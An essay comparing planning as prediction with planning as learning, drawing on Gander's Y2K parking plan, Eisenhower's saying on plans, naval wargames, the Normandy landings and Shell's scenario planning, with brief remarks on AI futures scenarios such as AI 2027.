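# Planning as Learning and Planning as Prediction: How Plans and AI Safety Scenarios Should Be Judged

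## Two standards for judging a plan

People who study planning disagree about how to tell a good plan from a bad one. One view is that a plan rests on a forecast and is about as good as that forecast. The other is that planning is useful because it trains the judgment of the people who do it, so they act better later even if events go nothing like the plan. Arie de Geus, who coordinated planning at the oil company Shell, published an article called "Planning as Learning" in 1988. According to the biographical page *Arie de Geus*, he believed that making decisions is fundamentally a learning process.

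### A parking plan for the wrong emergency

In the late 1990s many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because older programs stored the year as two digits and might misread "00" (the "Y2K" problem). If computers failed, airliners over the North Atlantic would need somewhere to land and wait. Gander, a small town in Newfoundland, Canada, has the first major airport on its side of the ocean, so the airport prepared to take scores of aircraft. One member of staff drew up a plan for where to park them, but the widespread computer failure never happened.

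On 11 September 2001, after the hijackings, the United States closed its airspace while hundreds of flights were still over the oceans. Transport Canada's *Four Days in September* counts 224 flights, with more than 33,000 passengers, that had to land at Canadian airports. Joseph Scanlon's *Helping the other victims of September 11* (2003) reconstructs what happened at Gander. Before the closure, three of the airport's staff met to discuss how one would affect them. Nobody could find the old parking plan, made for Y2K, but one of the three had drawn it up and remembered it well enough to use it. Gander, a town of 10,347 people, offered to take as many as 50 flights and received 38, carrying 6,600 passengers. The airport parked the planes on a closed runway and other spare pavement. *Passengers stranded on 9/11 plan return to Gander*, a CTV News report from shortly before the tenth anniversary,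 also credits the Y2K plan for the smooth landing and parking, but doesn't mention that the written copy was missing.

The plan was useful even though the emergency it was written for never happened. Judged as a prediction, it looks like a failure. That judgment is slightly unfair, because a contingency plan only supposes that something *might* happen, and nobody at Gander had to believe that the computers would fail.

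It is harder to say how much the planning helped. Scanlon gives eight reasons why Gander coped, and ranks the plans fourth. His top reason is that each of the town's several operations centres took charge of a separate job and stuck to it. Many of the people involved also had experience from working through an air crash at Gander in 1985 that killed 256 people.

Other airports managed without a plan of this kind. According to Daily Hive's *Vancouver International Airport's own 'Come From Away'*, Vancouver staff began drawing up a parking plan when more than 60 aircraft were already on the ground, and they ended up parking aircraft on two runways and the taxiways. The trade magazine Fire Fighting in Canada quotes an airport emergency officer whose manual covered crashes, hijackings and hostages but not mass diversion. Scanlon's later comparison, *Parallel Planning, Local Solutions*, covers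 four Newfoundland airports that together took in 88 flights and about 12,000 people. Each adapted an existing plan, and all four coped. Because all four had plans, the comparison cannot show how an airport without one would have done. The remembered plan probably saved Gander some time and a few mistakes, but it does not deserve credit for the whole response.

The town's other preparations were wrong in more ordinary ways, about how many people would come and what they would need. The provincial social services agency had identified shelters for 1,500 evacuees and needed room for more than four times as many. The town's own plan designated the community centre as a morgue, which makes sense for an air crash. Instead, it was used to store food, with the ice rink as a giant refrigerator. Still, the staff started the day with a list of buildings and some idea of what each could hold.

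Computerworld's *Y2K plans aided recovery* reported a similar story from New York after the attacks that month. John McCarthy, a former deputy director of the American government's Y2K coordination centre, credited Y2K planning with helping financial firms recover. He had helped run the Y2K effort, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

### Plans, forecasts, scenarios and mental models

A **plan** is a stated course of action and the assumptions about the future it rests on. **Planning** is the activity of making a plan by gathering facts, working through consequences, rehearsing and revising. In Gander the plan went missing, but the planner still remembered what he had learned from making it.

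A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date so that somebody can check it later. Armstrong (1983), in *Strategic Planning And Forecasting Fundamentals*, distinguishes forecasting from planning, which concerns what a firm should do. Planners propose strategies, forecasters estimate how likely a given environment is and what will happen if the firm tries each strategy in it, and the planners use those estimates to choose.

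Armstrong's main example is the Edsel, a large, ornate car that Ford brought out in 1957. By the time it went on sale, small foreign cars were gaining ground and a mild recession had begun. Ford lost $350 million. Armstrong criticizes Ford both for misreading the market and for having no plan in case it did. He recommends contingency plans for environments that differ sharply from the expected one. So a planner can take forecasting seriously and still prepare for more than one future.

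A **scenario** is a connected story of how events could unfold. Its writer may offer it as a best guess, as one possibility among several, or as a recommendation. This definition is broader than the ones many professionals use. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a common core. By that standard, a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of alternatives. A lone best-guess story would fail the last condition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change goes further, stating in a 2014 glossary reproduced on the openmod wiki that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Spaniol and Rowland note, however, that one school of scenario writing works from probable futures and another from preferred ones, while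 the most prominent school, which Shell helped to develop, requires only that a story be plausible. The writer's aim matters a good deal when judging a scenario, since a preferred future's failure to arrive does not make it a bad forecast.

The last term is the **mental model**, a person's picture of how a situation works, which they use to interpret events and choose actions. The Gander planner's mental model of his airport had large aircraft parked all over it. If planning teaches people anything, most of what they learn goes into their mental models.

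With these terms the two views become exact:

- **Planning as prediction:** a plan is good in so far as the future it assumes comes about.
- **Planning as learning:** planning is good in so far as it improves the later judgment and action of those who took part.

The two standards don't contradict each other, because planning as prediction is a standard for plans and planning as learning is a standard for the activity of planning. One could accept both and say that Gander had a poor plan but did some good planning. The standards conflict only when someone adds a claim about how much a good plan matters compared with good planning. Dwight Eisenhower made such a claim in November 1957, when he repeated a line he had heard long before in the Army. The Eisenhower Library records it as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything."

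### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that planning is really about learning can mean at least three things.

The **weak claim** is that planning has some benefit besides prediction. Few people would deny it after hearing about Gander. A case from Armstrong's chapter also supports it. A 1979 study by Griffith and Wellman of expansion plans in six hospitals found that the hospitals had ignored forecasts of falling demand and built too much. The forecasts did no good because they changed nobody's mind, so a plan needs something besides an accurate forecast to be useful.

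Even the weak claim would be false in an organisation where people who have planned decide no better afterwards than equally experienced people who haven't. Planning may also do harm. Armstrong reports that some critics think formal planning makes organisations rigid and less creative, and a planner who has spent months working on one picture of the future may find it hard to consider others.

The **middle claim** is that the learning is worth more than the prediction. Anecdotes are poor evidence for this because they don't reliably measure how large each benefit is. A fair test would compare the decisions of people who had planned hard around a forecast that turned out wrong with those of people who had simply received a correct forecast. Nobody ran that test at Gander. Vancouver's improvised parking suggests, if anything, that the benefit of having planned was modest at Gander, although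 Vancouver's far bigger airport makes the comparison awkward.

The **strong claim** is that accuracy is irrelevant to a plan's worth. Gander doesn't support it. The plan was wrong about the cause and the date, but it was right that scores of airliners might one day arrive at once and need to park for a long time. If its author had prepared for two extra flights, there would have been little worth remembering, and if he had been wrong about which pavement could bear a loaded jet, his good memory would have been dangerous. A defender of the strong claim can reply that the pavement's strength is a fact about the present, not a forecast. That reply has some force, but it makes a large concession, that what people learn from a plan has to be true of something.

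If planning has some value and accuracy contributes nothing to it, the strong claim implies the other two, and the middle claim implies the weak one. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. A tempting mistake is to argue for the weak claim, which is easy, and then excuse a bad forecast as if one had established the strong claim. The arguments of Eisenhower, de Geus and their critics, as well as the later experiments, therefore need to be assessed against each of the three claims separately.

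### Who learns, and what is on trial

"Planning is learning" also doesn't specify who learns. At Gander, it was mainly the person who wrote the plan. He had worked out how to fit aircraft onto the airfield, and he still remembered how two years later.

An organisation's learning is separate from that of its planners, and should be judged by what remains when they leave. The airport had mislaid the document, and if its author had retired that summer, it would have lost his knowledge too. In other respects the airport had learned rather well. It opened its emergency control centre, if only briefly, each time an incoming aircraft reported an emergency on board, so the whole staff knew the routine and it did not depend on one person's memory.

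The definition of planning as learning covers only people who took part, because the usual argument is that they learn from the work of gathering information, revising, and being forced to decide. Readers who took no part may still learn something, and some scenarios are written for that purpose. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, presents its stories of the future as a help to policymakers. But a benefit to readers needs its own evidence, separate from any claim about what the writers learned. Accuracy probably also matters more for readers, because they mostly have just the story, without the writers' knowledge of where they guessed and which alternatives they rejected.

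It helps to judge a written plan separately from the activity of planning. Anyone can check a dated plan against what happened, even a stranger who dislikes the people who wrote it. Judging the activity requires evidence about what the participants believed and did before and after. Confusing the two can lead people to conclude that the months spent on a wrong document were wasted. It can also lead them to defend a wrong document because its writers learned a lot, which may be true but gives nobody else a reason to believe what they wrote.

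In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, the question arises because researchers have published detailed, dated stories about how such systems could arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also defends the exercise because it made the team notice questions they had missed. The same team's sequel, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, praises Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommends *AI 2027* for the questions it raises, since "nobody has a crystal ball". A commenter in Tremlett's (2026) forum thread, *AI 2040*, struggles to see whom such scenarios are for. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President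 Vance, according to the podcast announcement *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and almost none of them helped write it.

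## Eisenhower's saying and the military case for planning

### Three versions of the saying

Eisenhower never claimed to have invented the line. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* finds an early version in his 1950 letter to an American diplomat. In it he credits an unnamed "very successful soldier" with the remark that "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." The idea is older than the letter. A British war correspondent wrote in 1877 that "plans are worthless when the fighting is once begun", and Winston Churchill thought the best generals arrive at the results of planning "without being tied to plans".

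The famous version of the saying, that plans are worthless but planning is everything, comes from Eisenhower's speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve on 14 November 1957. His *Executive Order 10660* (1956) had created the Reserve to train people from business and government for senior federal jobs in an emergency. A Wall Street Journal editorial reported that some of his listeners reacted as if he were talking in riddles.

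Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president, gave a third version in his 1962 book *Six Crises*. In it, according to the quotations site WIST (2010), Eisenhower said he had "always found" in preparing for battle that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable".

The three versions differ in meaning. The soldier in the 1950 letter was talking about plans made in peacetime, before anyone knows which war is coming, and "of no particular value" is milder than "worthless". The 1957 speech is about emergencies. Nixon's version is about battle, and it presents a remark that Eisenhower had passed on as a lesson from his own experience. A general could easily see little value in peacetime plans but still rely on a plan drawn up last week against a known enemy. Nixon's version is the broadest of the three and the least reliable, since it comes secondhand.

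### The maps of Alsace-Lorraine

*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints the story Eisenhower told before the line. Before America entered the First World War, he said, the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, taught its courses using maps of Alsace-Lorraine, then part of Germany, and of Champagne in France. Some young reformers thought it silly to study such distant places. They brought in maps of places where the American army "just might fight a battle", including Leavenworth and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

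The story is roughly true. The University of Illinois's *War Games!* (2016) describes a surviving Leavenworth map and quotes the school's annual reports. In 1908 the Army depended on a German map made for war games, though the account leaves out which region it showed. By its 1909 report, the school had issued twenty sheets of its own Leavenworth map and started a map of Gettysburg. American troops did most of their fighting in France in 1918, so the time between the new maps and the fighting was closer to nine years than two. The reports also give practical reasons for the change. A German sheet cost about eighteen cents, while an officer could buy all twenty Leavenworth sheets for thirty-five cents, and the school thought its own map was better than any foreign one it had.

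Americans did end up in Lorraine. In September 1918 they attacked the St. Mihiel salient, a bulge in the German line. The salient protected the German stronghold of Metz, according to the American Battle Monuments Commission's *American Operations in the St. Mihiel Region*.

The story is an odd illustration of the saying. The reformers forecast where the Army might fight, and they were wrong. The old maps showed the right ground, though probably by luck, since Germany led the world in war-game maps and the school at Leavenworth had been using what it could get. Someone who judges a plan only by its forecast could tell the same story and conclude that the school should have kept its old maps.

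The story supports the saying only if officers who trained on Kansas farmland went on to do well in France because moving troops and writing orders are much the same anywhere. Eisenhower didn't say that they did, but there is some evidence for it. George Marshall, later the Army's chief of staff, studied and taught at Leavenworth between 1906 and 1910, and in September 1918 he organised the move of several hundred thousand men from St. Mihiel to the next offensive in about two weeks. But Marshall was at Leavenworth while the school was changing its maps, so he may well have practised on both the old and the new ones.

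Keeping the old maps might not have helped much. The Osher Map Library's *Section Four* notes that nobody had surveyed many key places on the Western Front for years or even decades, and that the Americans relied on the French army for maps when they arrived.

### The argument, premise by premise

After the story Eisenhower gave an argument, which is better than the story. Spelled out, it goes like this:

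1. An emergency is by definition unexpected.
2. So it will not happen in the way the plan assumes.
3. People who have been planning know the problem, the resources they have to meet it, and one another.
4. So they will respond better than people who have not been planning.

Eisenhower stated the first two steps almost in those words. He went on to say that when the emergency comes, you should throw the old plans out of the window and start again, but that people who have done no planning won't know how to begin sensibly. He said planning keeps people "steeped in the character of the problem". The passage doesn't mention people getting to know one another, but that is a natural addition for a reserve of strangers who might have to run a government together.

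The weakest part of Eisenhower's argument is his definition of an emergency as unexpected. An event can be unexpected in its timing, its details or its kind, and most emergencies are unexpected only in timing and details. A fire brigade expects fires but doesn't know which house will burn. A hurricane can be an emergency even after three days of accurate warnings. The Executive Reserve itself rested on a fairly definite expectation that some crisis would one day leave the federal government short of managers. The day before the speech, in a broadcast on defence, Eisenhower had listed four tasks for the armed forces. Three were specific enough to plan for: deterring a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons, keeping forces flexible enough to meet aggression anywhere in the free world, and maintaining defences at home. Only the fourth was a reserve for "unforeseen emergency demands".

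A plan may fit an emergency fairly well if only the timing is a surprise. Part of a plan can still be useful even when other details are wrong. In 1941, in what became known as the Victory Plan, Major Albert Wedemeyer estimated that the United States would need an army of about 8.8 million men and more than 200 divisions to defeat Germany. The Army eventually raised only about 90 divisions, but its total size was close to his estimate, so discarding the whole plan would have meant losing an accurate figure for manpower.

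Soldiers disagree about which part of planning to value. Colonel Harold Nelson takes Eisenhower's view in his foreword to Kirkpatrick's Army history of the Victory Plan, which he recommends more for the thought process of Wedemeyer and his colleagues than for their figures. A former military planner who reposted Quote Investigator's article on his blog disagrees with the saying, and writes that without plans "you are winging it". He points out that officers keep contingency plans on file, test them in exercises and take them out again as a crisis approaches.

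Planners plausibly come to know the problem better, but this helps only if they are present when the emergency arrives, as the planner at Gander was. The person in charge may have read only a summary of their work. Planners can also learn a lot about a problem that differs from the one they end up facing.

The definition of "emergency" can't settle whether planners then respond better, because that is a question of fact. A fair test would compare them with people who spent the same hours on something else, such as drills or building up spare stocks. A defence of detailed planning on Wavell Room, a British military website, argues that even work that feels excessive at the time prepares a staff to take opportunities when they appear. That is plausible and fits what many officers report, but it is an opinion rather than the result of such a test.

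If all four steps hold, they would establish the weak claim, that planning has some benefit besides prediction, and perhaps the middle claim for emergencies that are strange enough. They would not show that plans are worthless, because people come to know a problem thoroughly by trying to write a plan that would work. Officers who knew their plan would be discarded would not argue very hard about it.

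Eisenhower was not recommending improvisation either. In his 1956 convention speech, quoted by the Eisenhower Library, he described a predecessor who compared himself to a football quarterback, unable to call the next play until he saw how the last one turned out. Eisenhower said this was "no way to run a government".

### Moltke on first contact

Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, had made a more careful claim. He wrote in an 1871 essay on strategy that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The popular version is that no plan survives contact with the enemy, but Moltke was writing about how certain a plan can be after that first encounter.

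Before that moment, Moltke thought, a staff could work out the mobilisation, rail transport and starting positions of the armies long in advance. It had to get the starting positions right, because an army could hardly correct a mistake in them during the rest of the campaign. In 1870 his staff's railway timetables brought the German armies to the French frontier in under three weeks.

Moltke called strategy a system of expedients. After the first big battle, a commander faces situations that nobody could have foreseen, because the enemy makes his own choices and has just won or lost a battle. Moltke's distinction between the enemy's choices and matters such as train movements is more useful than Eisenhower's definition of an emergency, because a planner can apply it to a plan one part at a time. The parts that depend on his own side's trains, ships and stores deserve a good deal of trust,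 and much more than those that depend on what an opponent decides next month.

### The Naval War College's Pacific games

People who believe in planning as training often cite the US Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island. Between the world wars, its students spent much of their time on wargames, exercises in which people play the actors in a situation and respond to one another's moves. The students commanded model fleets on a floor marked as sea. They wrote orders, and umpires used the rules to determine who had sighted whom and which ships had sunk. Afterwards everyone reviewed what had happened. The usual enemy was "Orange", the American code name for Japan.

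Norman Friedman tells the history of these games in *Winning a Future War* (2018). The rules for aircraft appear to have been thorough. His appendix on them has headings for bombing, torpedo attack, anti-aircraft fire, and aircraft navigation and reliability, according to the contents list at GPO, the US government's publisher.

Chester Nimitz, who studied at the college in the early 1920s, commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war. He later said that officers at Newport had re-enacted the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots crashed their aircraft into ships. RockyMountainNavy (2019), in *Wargame History*, quotes Friedman's different wording of the remark, in which "someone or other at the college experienced everything that happened in the Pacific", apart from the kamikazes. This is a much weaker claim, because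 over twenty years of games someone will meet almost everything, but the officer who lost his carriers in a game in 1928 may not be the admiral who needs to remember it in 1942.

Even the smaller claim is too generous. Japanese night torpedo attacks badly surprised the US Navy around Guadalcanal in 1942. At Savo Island that August, the Allies lost four cruisers in a night battle and sank no Japanese ship. Japanese torpedoes ran much farther than American officers thought possible, and wargame umpires who shared that belief could hardly have prepared anyone for them. Any game about poorly understood weapons has this problem, including today's wargames about advanced AI.

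Historians' accounts of what the officers learned are better evidence than Nimitz's praise, because they describe how the learning happened. In the college's games, players found that a great deal depended on how many planes a carrier could get into the air at once, because its planes arrive all together, while guns fire continuously. Joseph Reeves worked on these questions at the college, then took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tried out the idea on a real ship. He made the crew of the *Langley*, the first American carrier, launch and land planes faster and carry far more of them than before. In a passage that RockyMountainNavy quotes, Friedman describes the college as the fleet's "strategic and tactical laboratory", working alongside the Fleet Problems, the Navy's large exercises at sea.

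For years many American planners wanted the fleet to sail straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. When officers played this out, the fleet tended to arrive damaged, short of fuel and very far from a dock that could repair it. By the mid-1930s the planners had largely turned to a slower advance that would capture island bases on the way, which is roughly how the Navy fought the war. They had learned something from a bad plan before anyone died carrying it out, and Shell's planners later hoped for much the same from their exercises with oil managers.

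It is harder to say how much the games contributed to victory. The Navy's summary of Friedman's book calls their contribution to the new carrier fleet "enormous, and perhaps decisive", but the Navy published the book and is hardly neutral. A review at StrategyPage finds his case strong but mentions other explanations, including the quality of the Naval Academy's graduates, Admiral Moffett's long tenure as head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, and Reeves's time with the *Langley*.

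Japan's navy lost even though it also played wargames. According to Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval airman, an umpire at a 1942 rehearsal for the attack on Midway ruled that American bombs had sunk two Japanese carriers, and the admiral in charge reduced the number of hits so that only one sank. Weeks later, American dive-bombers wrecked all four carriers Japan sent. If Fuchida's account is right, the game produced a useful warning and the admiral overruled it.

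The Newport games also give little support to the view that accuracy is irrelevant, because the college had the right enemy, the right ocean and roughly the right ships. Its games about wars that never happened would be a better test. Friedman's chapter on cruisers covers three years of games about a war between the United States ("Blue") and Britain ("Red"). If those games taught officers something useful about cruisers, they did so even though the war never came. But the British cruisers were real ships, and the officers still needed roughly accurate rules for how far a cruiser could shoot and how much damage it could take.

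### The Normandy landings

Eisenhower's most famous operation is hard to reconcile with his saying. On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed more than 130,000 men in Normandy from the sea, and over 20,000 more by parachute and glider. They used nearly 7,000 vessels. Planners had settled which unit would board which craft, in what order the craft would cross, and when each would reach the beach.

They had also chosen a date that would give moonlight for the airborne troops, enough daylight for naval gunners to aim, and a low but rising tide soon after dawn, so that engineers could find and clear the obstacles on the beaches. Only a few days in a month offered all three. The tide turned later on the eastern beaches, so most of the British and Canadian troops landed about an hour after the Americans. Nobody could have improvised such an operation that morning. Landing craft take months to build, and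 a shortage had already helped to push the invasion back from May to June.

Most of this work came before what Moltke called first contact with the enemy, so a staff could plan it with some confidence. It depended on the Allies' own ships and on tides, which are about as predictable as anything in war. The weather was less predictable, and the landings needed a good forecast. Eisenhower had meant to land on 5 June, postponed because of a storm, and went ahead on the 6th because his meteorologists correctly forecast a short break in the weather. The next suitable tides came around 19 June, when one of the worst summer storms in decades hit the Channel.

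Eisenhower treated the plan as something that had to be right. The National WWII Museum's *The Words of War* recounts that at the last full review, on 15 May, he told everyone present that it was their duty to speak up if they saw a flaw. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Speech Eisenhower Prepared If Normandy Invasion Failed* reproduces the message he drafted to release if the landings failed. In it he took all the blame, but defended his choice of time and place as resting on "the best information available". He would have had little reason to mention that information if he had thought the plan worthless.

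Once the fighting began, the plan matched events much less well. Many paratroopers landed miles from their drop zones. At Omaha beach the bombers missed the German defences, and most of one battalion's floating tanks sank. The British planned to take Caen on the first day but needed about six weeks. Currents carried the first troops at Utah beach more than a mile south of their target, and Brigadier General Theodore Roosevelt Jr. decided to fight from where they had landed.

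Well-prepared officers should behave this way if Eisenhower's argument is right. But Roosevelt could change the landing place because more men, tanks and ammunition were already on their way, in an order written down months before. The loading lists for several thousand ships were far too long for anyone to memorize, as the man at Gander could with his parking plan. If the staff had lost those lists, what they had learned from writing them would not have got the army across the Channel.

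## Arie de Geus and planning as learning at Shell

An oil company has to order ships, platforms and refineries years before they are ready, without knowing what the market will be like by then. For a long time this was fairly easy. In his *Stockton Lecture* at London Business School, de Geus (1990) recalled heated discussions in the 1950s and 1960s about whether demand would grow by 5.6 or 5.7 per cent the next year. By the 1980s demand sometimes shrank, the oil price moved between $10 and $35 a barrel, and a company could build a refinery and then have no use for it.

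De Geus's 1988 article, "Planning as Learning", was partly a contribution to an argument inside Shell. According to *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a page on his website, there was a lot of scepticism about whether the verb "to learn" applied to top-level decisions in such a sophisticated company. The article's best-known line, reprinted in Arthur D. Little's *The Challenges of Profound Change*, is that a company's only competitive advantage in future will be its managers' ability to learn faster than their competitors. De Geus explained the reasoning again in the 1990 lecture.

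### Why companies miss signals

De Geus began by observing that a third of the industrial companies on the 1970 Fortune 500 list had vanished by 1983. He put the average life of a company at only 40 to 50 years. The one-third figure probably overstates how many failed, since a company can also vanish by merging on good terms.

Shell's planners also studied long-lived companies that had come through some fundamental change with their identity intact. The 1988 article describes a survey of companies more than 75 years old, while The Systems Thinker's *The “Living” Company* gives the cut-off as 100 years. De Geus's examples include DuPont, the Hudson's Bay Company and Stora, a 700-year-old Swedish firm. He thought these companies had mostly noticed the signals of a major change and acted before it became a crisis.

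Many other companies miss the signals, and de Geus disliked the usual explanation, that their managers are blind, deaf or stupid. He offered two others, the first from a psychology handbook. Early in the twentieth century, British explorers in the mountains of the Malay Peninsula met an isolated tribe that had not invented the wheel. They took its chief, a highly intelligent man, around Singapore for a day. When they questioned him afterwards, he seemed to have noticed only a man moving more bananas than anyone could carry. The man was using a cart. The moral is that people cannot see what they have never experienced. The story sounds a little too neat, and if the moral were literally true, nobody would learn anything new. De Geus did not think this explanation was enough, because old companies with plenty of experience miss signals too.

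His other explanation came from the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar. Ingvar proposed that the brain constantly makes plans for the coming minutes, days and years, stores them as a "memory of the future", and uses them to pick out which incoming information matters. De Geus's example is a Frenchman in London who intends to drive to Dover that evening and catch a ferry. When the morning news mentions a walk-out at Dover, he notices because it affects his plan, while most listeners barely hear it.

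De Geus introduced this filter as a hypothesis, but a few sentences later he treated it as a clear finding and applied it to whole companies. He said that a company with a single operating plan has a one-track mind and will notice very little. That may be right, but it does not follow from anything about brains. The Frenchman is also a slightly awkward example, since the news matters to him only because he really is going to Dover. If he had the wrong port in mind, his stored plan would have made him listen for news of the wrong strike.

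### Decisions, delay and play

After managers notice a signal, they have to fit it into their picture of the company and the world, draw conclusions, and act. De Geus pointed out that many psychologists define learning by much the same steps, and concluded that making a decision is a kind of learning. This kind of learning is slow. For changes such as closing a factory, he and his colleagues had measured 18 months between signal and action, and in some cases five years or more.

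Part of the delay comes from the need for everyone with the power to act to go through the steps. Telling them the answer works badly. De Geus cited research in which learners took in, on average, a quarter of what a teacher told them. Managers mostly talk. Each explains how he sees the situation until they share a rough mental model, and then somebody asks what would happen if they took a particular action. Meanwhile, people with something to lose start to negotiate. Others remember what worked twenty years ago, or cut costs and hope the trouble will pass.

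This is why de Geus wanted planning to change managers' mental models. An accurate report achieves very little until managers have made it part of their own understanding. The hospitals in Armstrong's chapter, which expanded despite correct forecasts of falling demand, would have been a good example for his argument.

However, a decision can count as "learning" and still be wrong. A board can receive a signal, misinterpret it, reach a wrong conclusion and act on it. Learning faster is an advantage only if the conclusions are mostly right. The word "only" in de Geus's famous line is also too strong for an oil company, which gets much of its advantage from owning oil reserves.

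He proposed play as a remedy for the delay. A child can try things on a doll that her mother would not let her try on her baby brother. British Airways pilots spend a long time in a simulator before they fly a 747, but he complained that managers learn to run a company by experimenting on the real one. He wanted them to practise on computer models of their company or its market, which Seymour Papert of MIT called "microworlds". In these models, they could take the company through extreme situations without fearing the consequences.

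De Geus reported that separating this stage from the decision made getting from signal to action three times faster, which would cut 18 months to six. He did not say which decisions he had compared. Managers who agree to such sessions may already be quicker to change.

### The oil-price exercise of 1985

The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* gives the fullest account of his best-known example. In 1985, with oil at $28 a barrel and rising, Shell's planners brought the top managers together and asked them to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16, from $30 at the end of 1985. (People often retell the story with a price of $15.) De Geus recalled that $16 was "the end of the world to oil people". The planners asked the managers what their government would do, what their competitors would do, and what, if anything, they would do themselves. The managers were not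 there to debate whether the price would fall that far.

The actual oil price began to fall in December 1985, and by April 1986 it was $10. After the exercise, Shell had assigned 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. While other companies announced mass layoffs and slowed their investment, Shell announced two new oil fields in the North Sea. It also gave its operating companies more freedom to adapt when its competitors were tightening central control.

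De Geus thought the kind of question the managers had discussed mattered most. Daniel Yergin, an energy consultant, told him that oil company boards had worried all through 1985 about *whether* the price would fall, but that he knew of none that had asked what they would do if it fell. If Yergin was right, Shell's rivals could see the danger about as well as Shell could but had not rehearsed a response. That makes the episode some evidence for the middle claim, that the learning is worth more than the prediction.

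The evidence is thin, though. Yergin was giving an impression, and de Geus ran the department whose work he was praising. Neither gave figures on how much better Shell did than its rivals. Oil fields also take years to prepare, so Shell had probably done most of the work on the two North Sea fields before the price fell.

The imagined price was also a pretty good forecast. The planners described a fall of $14 in the right month, and the real fall was $20. If they had asked about oil at $50 instead, the managers would still have had some practice at thinking through a shock together, but they would hardly have wanted a cheaper platform as a result.

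A defender of de Geus can answer that a cheaper platform makes more money at any oil price, and that the managers also learned a conditional lesson of the form "if X happens, our plan fails at Y". If oil falls to $16, a platform designed for $28 may lose money, and that was true in 1985 whether or not the price ever fell. So the exercise shouldn't be judged by the price alone. But Shell's planners still had to choose X, and from many possible disasters they picked one that the whole industry was already worrying about.

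### Pierre Wack and the rain on the Ganges

De Geus inherited much of this approach from Pierre Wack, who directed the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the method developed. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are right fairly often, so people rely on them, and they then fail just when the world changes.

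Wack's first scenarios, at Shell's French company, gave managers nothing to act on. He had combined two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. A later set from London, built around taxes, growth and competing fuels, had the same problem. In his second article of that year, Wack recalled telling a well-known futurist that his six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable".

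Wack's team began to separate what was uncertain from what was settled. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that.

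For oil, the equivalent of the rain was the producing countries' interests. The planners compared each country's reserves with its ability to spend its oil income usefully. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but if it pumped as much as the West wanted, it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink, so it would want higher prices. Imports were rising fast in America, Europe and Japan. Wack concluded that no country had both the oil to meet this demand and a good reason to pump it.

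In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top management. Three involved a disruption of supply in 1975. The other three assumed there would be enough energy, mainly to show how much would have to go right. In one, which the planners called the "three miracles", Saudi Arabia had to produce 24 million barrels a day by 1985, every producer had to sell its oil as fast as customers wanted it, and no war or accident could interrupt the supply.

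The managers seemed to enjoy the presentations, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them. Wack drew the lesson he is now remembered for, that scenarios are "like water on a stone" unless they change how decision-makers picture reality. From then on he aimed to change the managers' mental models, and he treated a good document only as a means of doing so.

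This is close to de Geus's view, but Wack said more about what makes a mental model good. He wrote that managers praised for their judgment are those whose mental maps match the fundamentals of the real world. By that definition, a scenario that replaces one wrong map with another does not improve a manager's judgment, however deeply it affects the manager.

Wack's method also contains a lot of prediction. By 1973 the team regarded the oil shock as predetermined. They did not know when it would come, how high the price would go or how governments would react, but "we knew it would happen". They discarded the scenarios in which it did not happen and wrote two in which it came 5 or 15 years late. They considered both of these illusions, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Wack rejected single forecasts that extend a trend, but not forecasts of events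 already set in motion, such as a flood after heavy rain.

Shell's planners later described their work more modestly. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) says scenarios are "not projections, predictions, or preferences". Yet the method's admirers tend to praise it for its predictions. A profile of Wack in strategy+business credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of the energy crisis of 1973, the price shock of 1979, the collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. A Shell scenario planner likewise stressed in an interview with EarthSky that the scenarios helped the company understand the oil-price problems of the 1970s "in advance". Anticipating these events is a reason to admire Shell only if the accuracy of scenarios matters.

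### What Shell expected before October 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. By January 1974 the official price of Gulf crude was above $11 a barrel, roughly four times the price a year earlier.

How much of this Shell foresaw is disputed. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, went back to the company's scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He was not in the department before the shock, but he cites the documents by date and often by page. In a January 1971 paper, Shell could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973, four months after Wack's presentation, the price rose to $6.15 in the highest of the new scenarios, "Energy Crisis". A May 1973 paper described a threat to the industrial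 world's well-being and called its own scenario "an extreme assumption".

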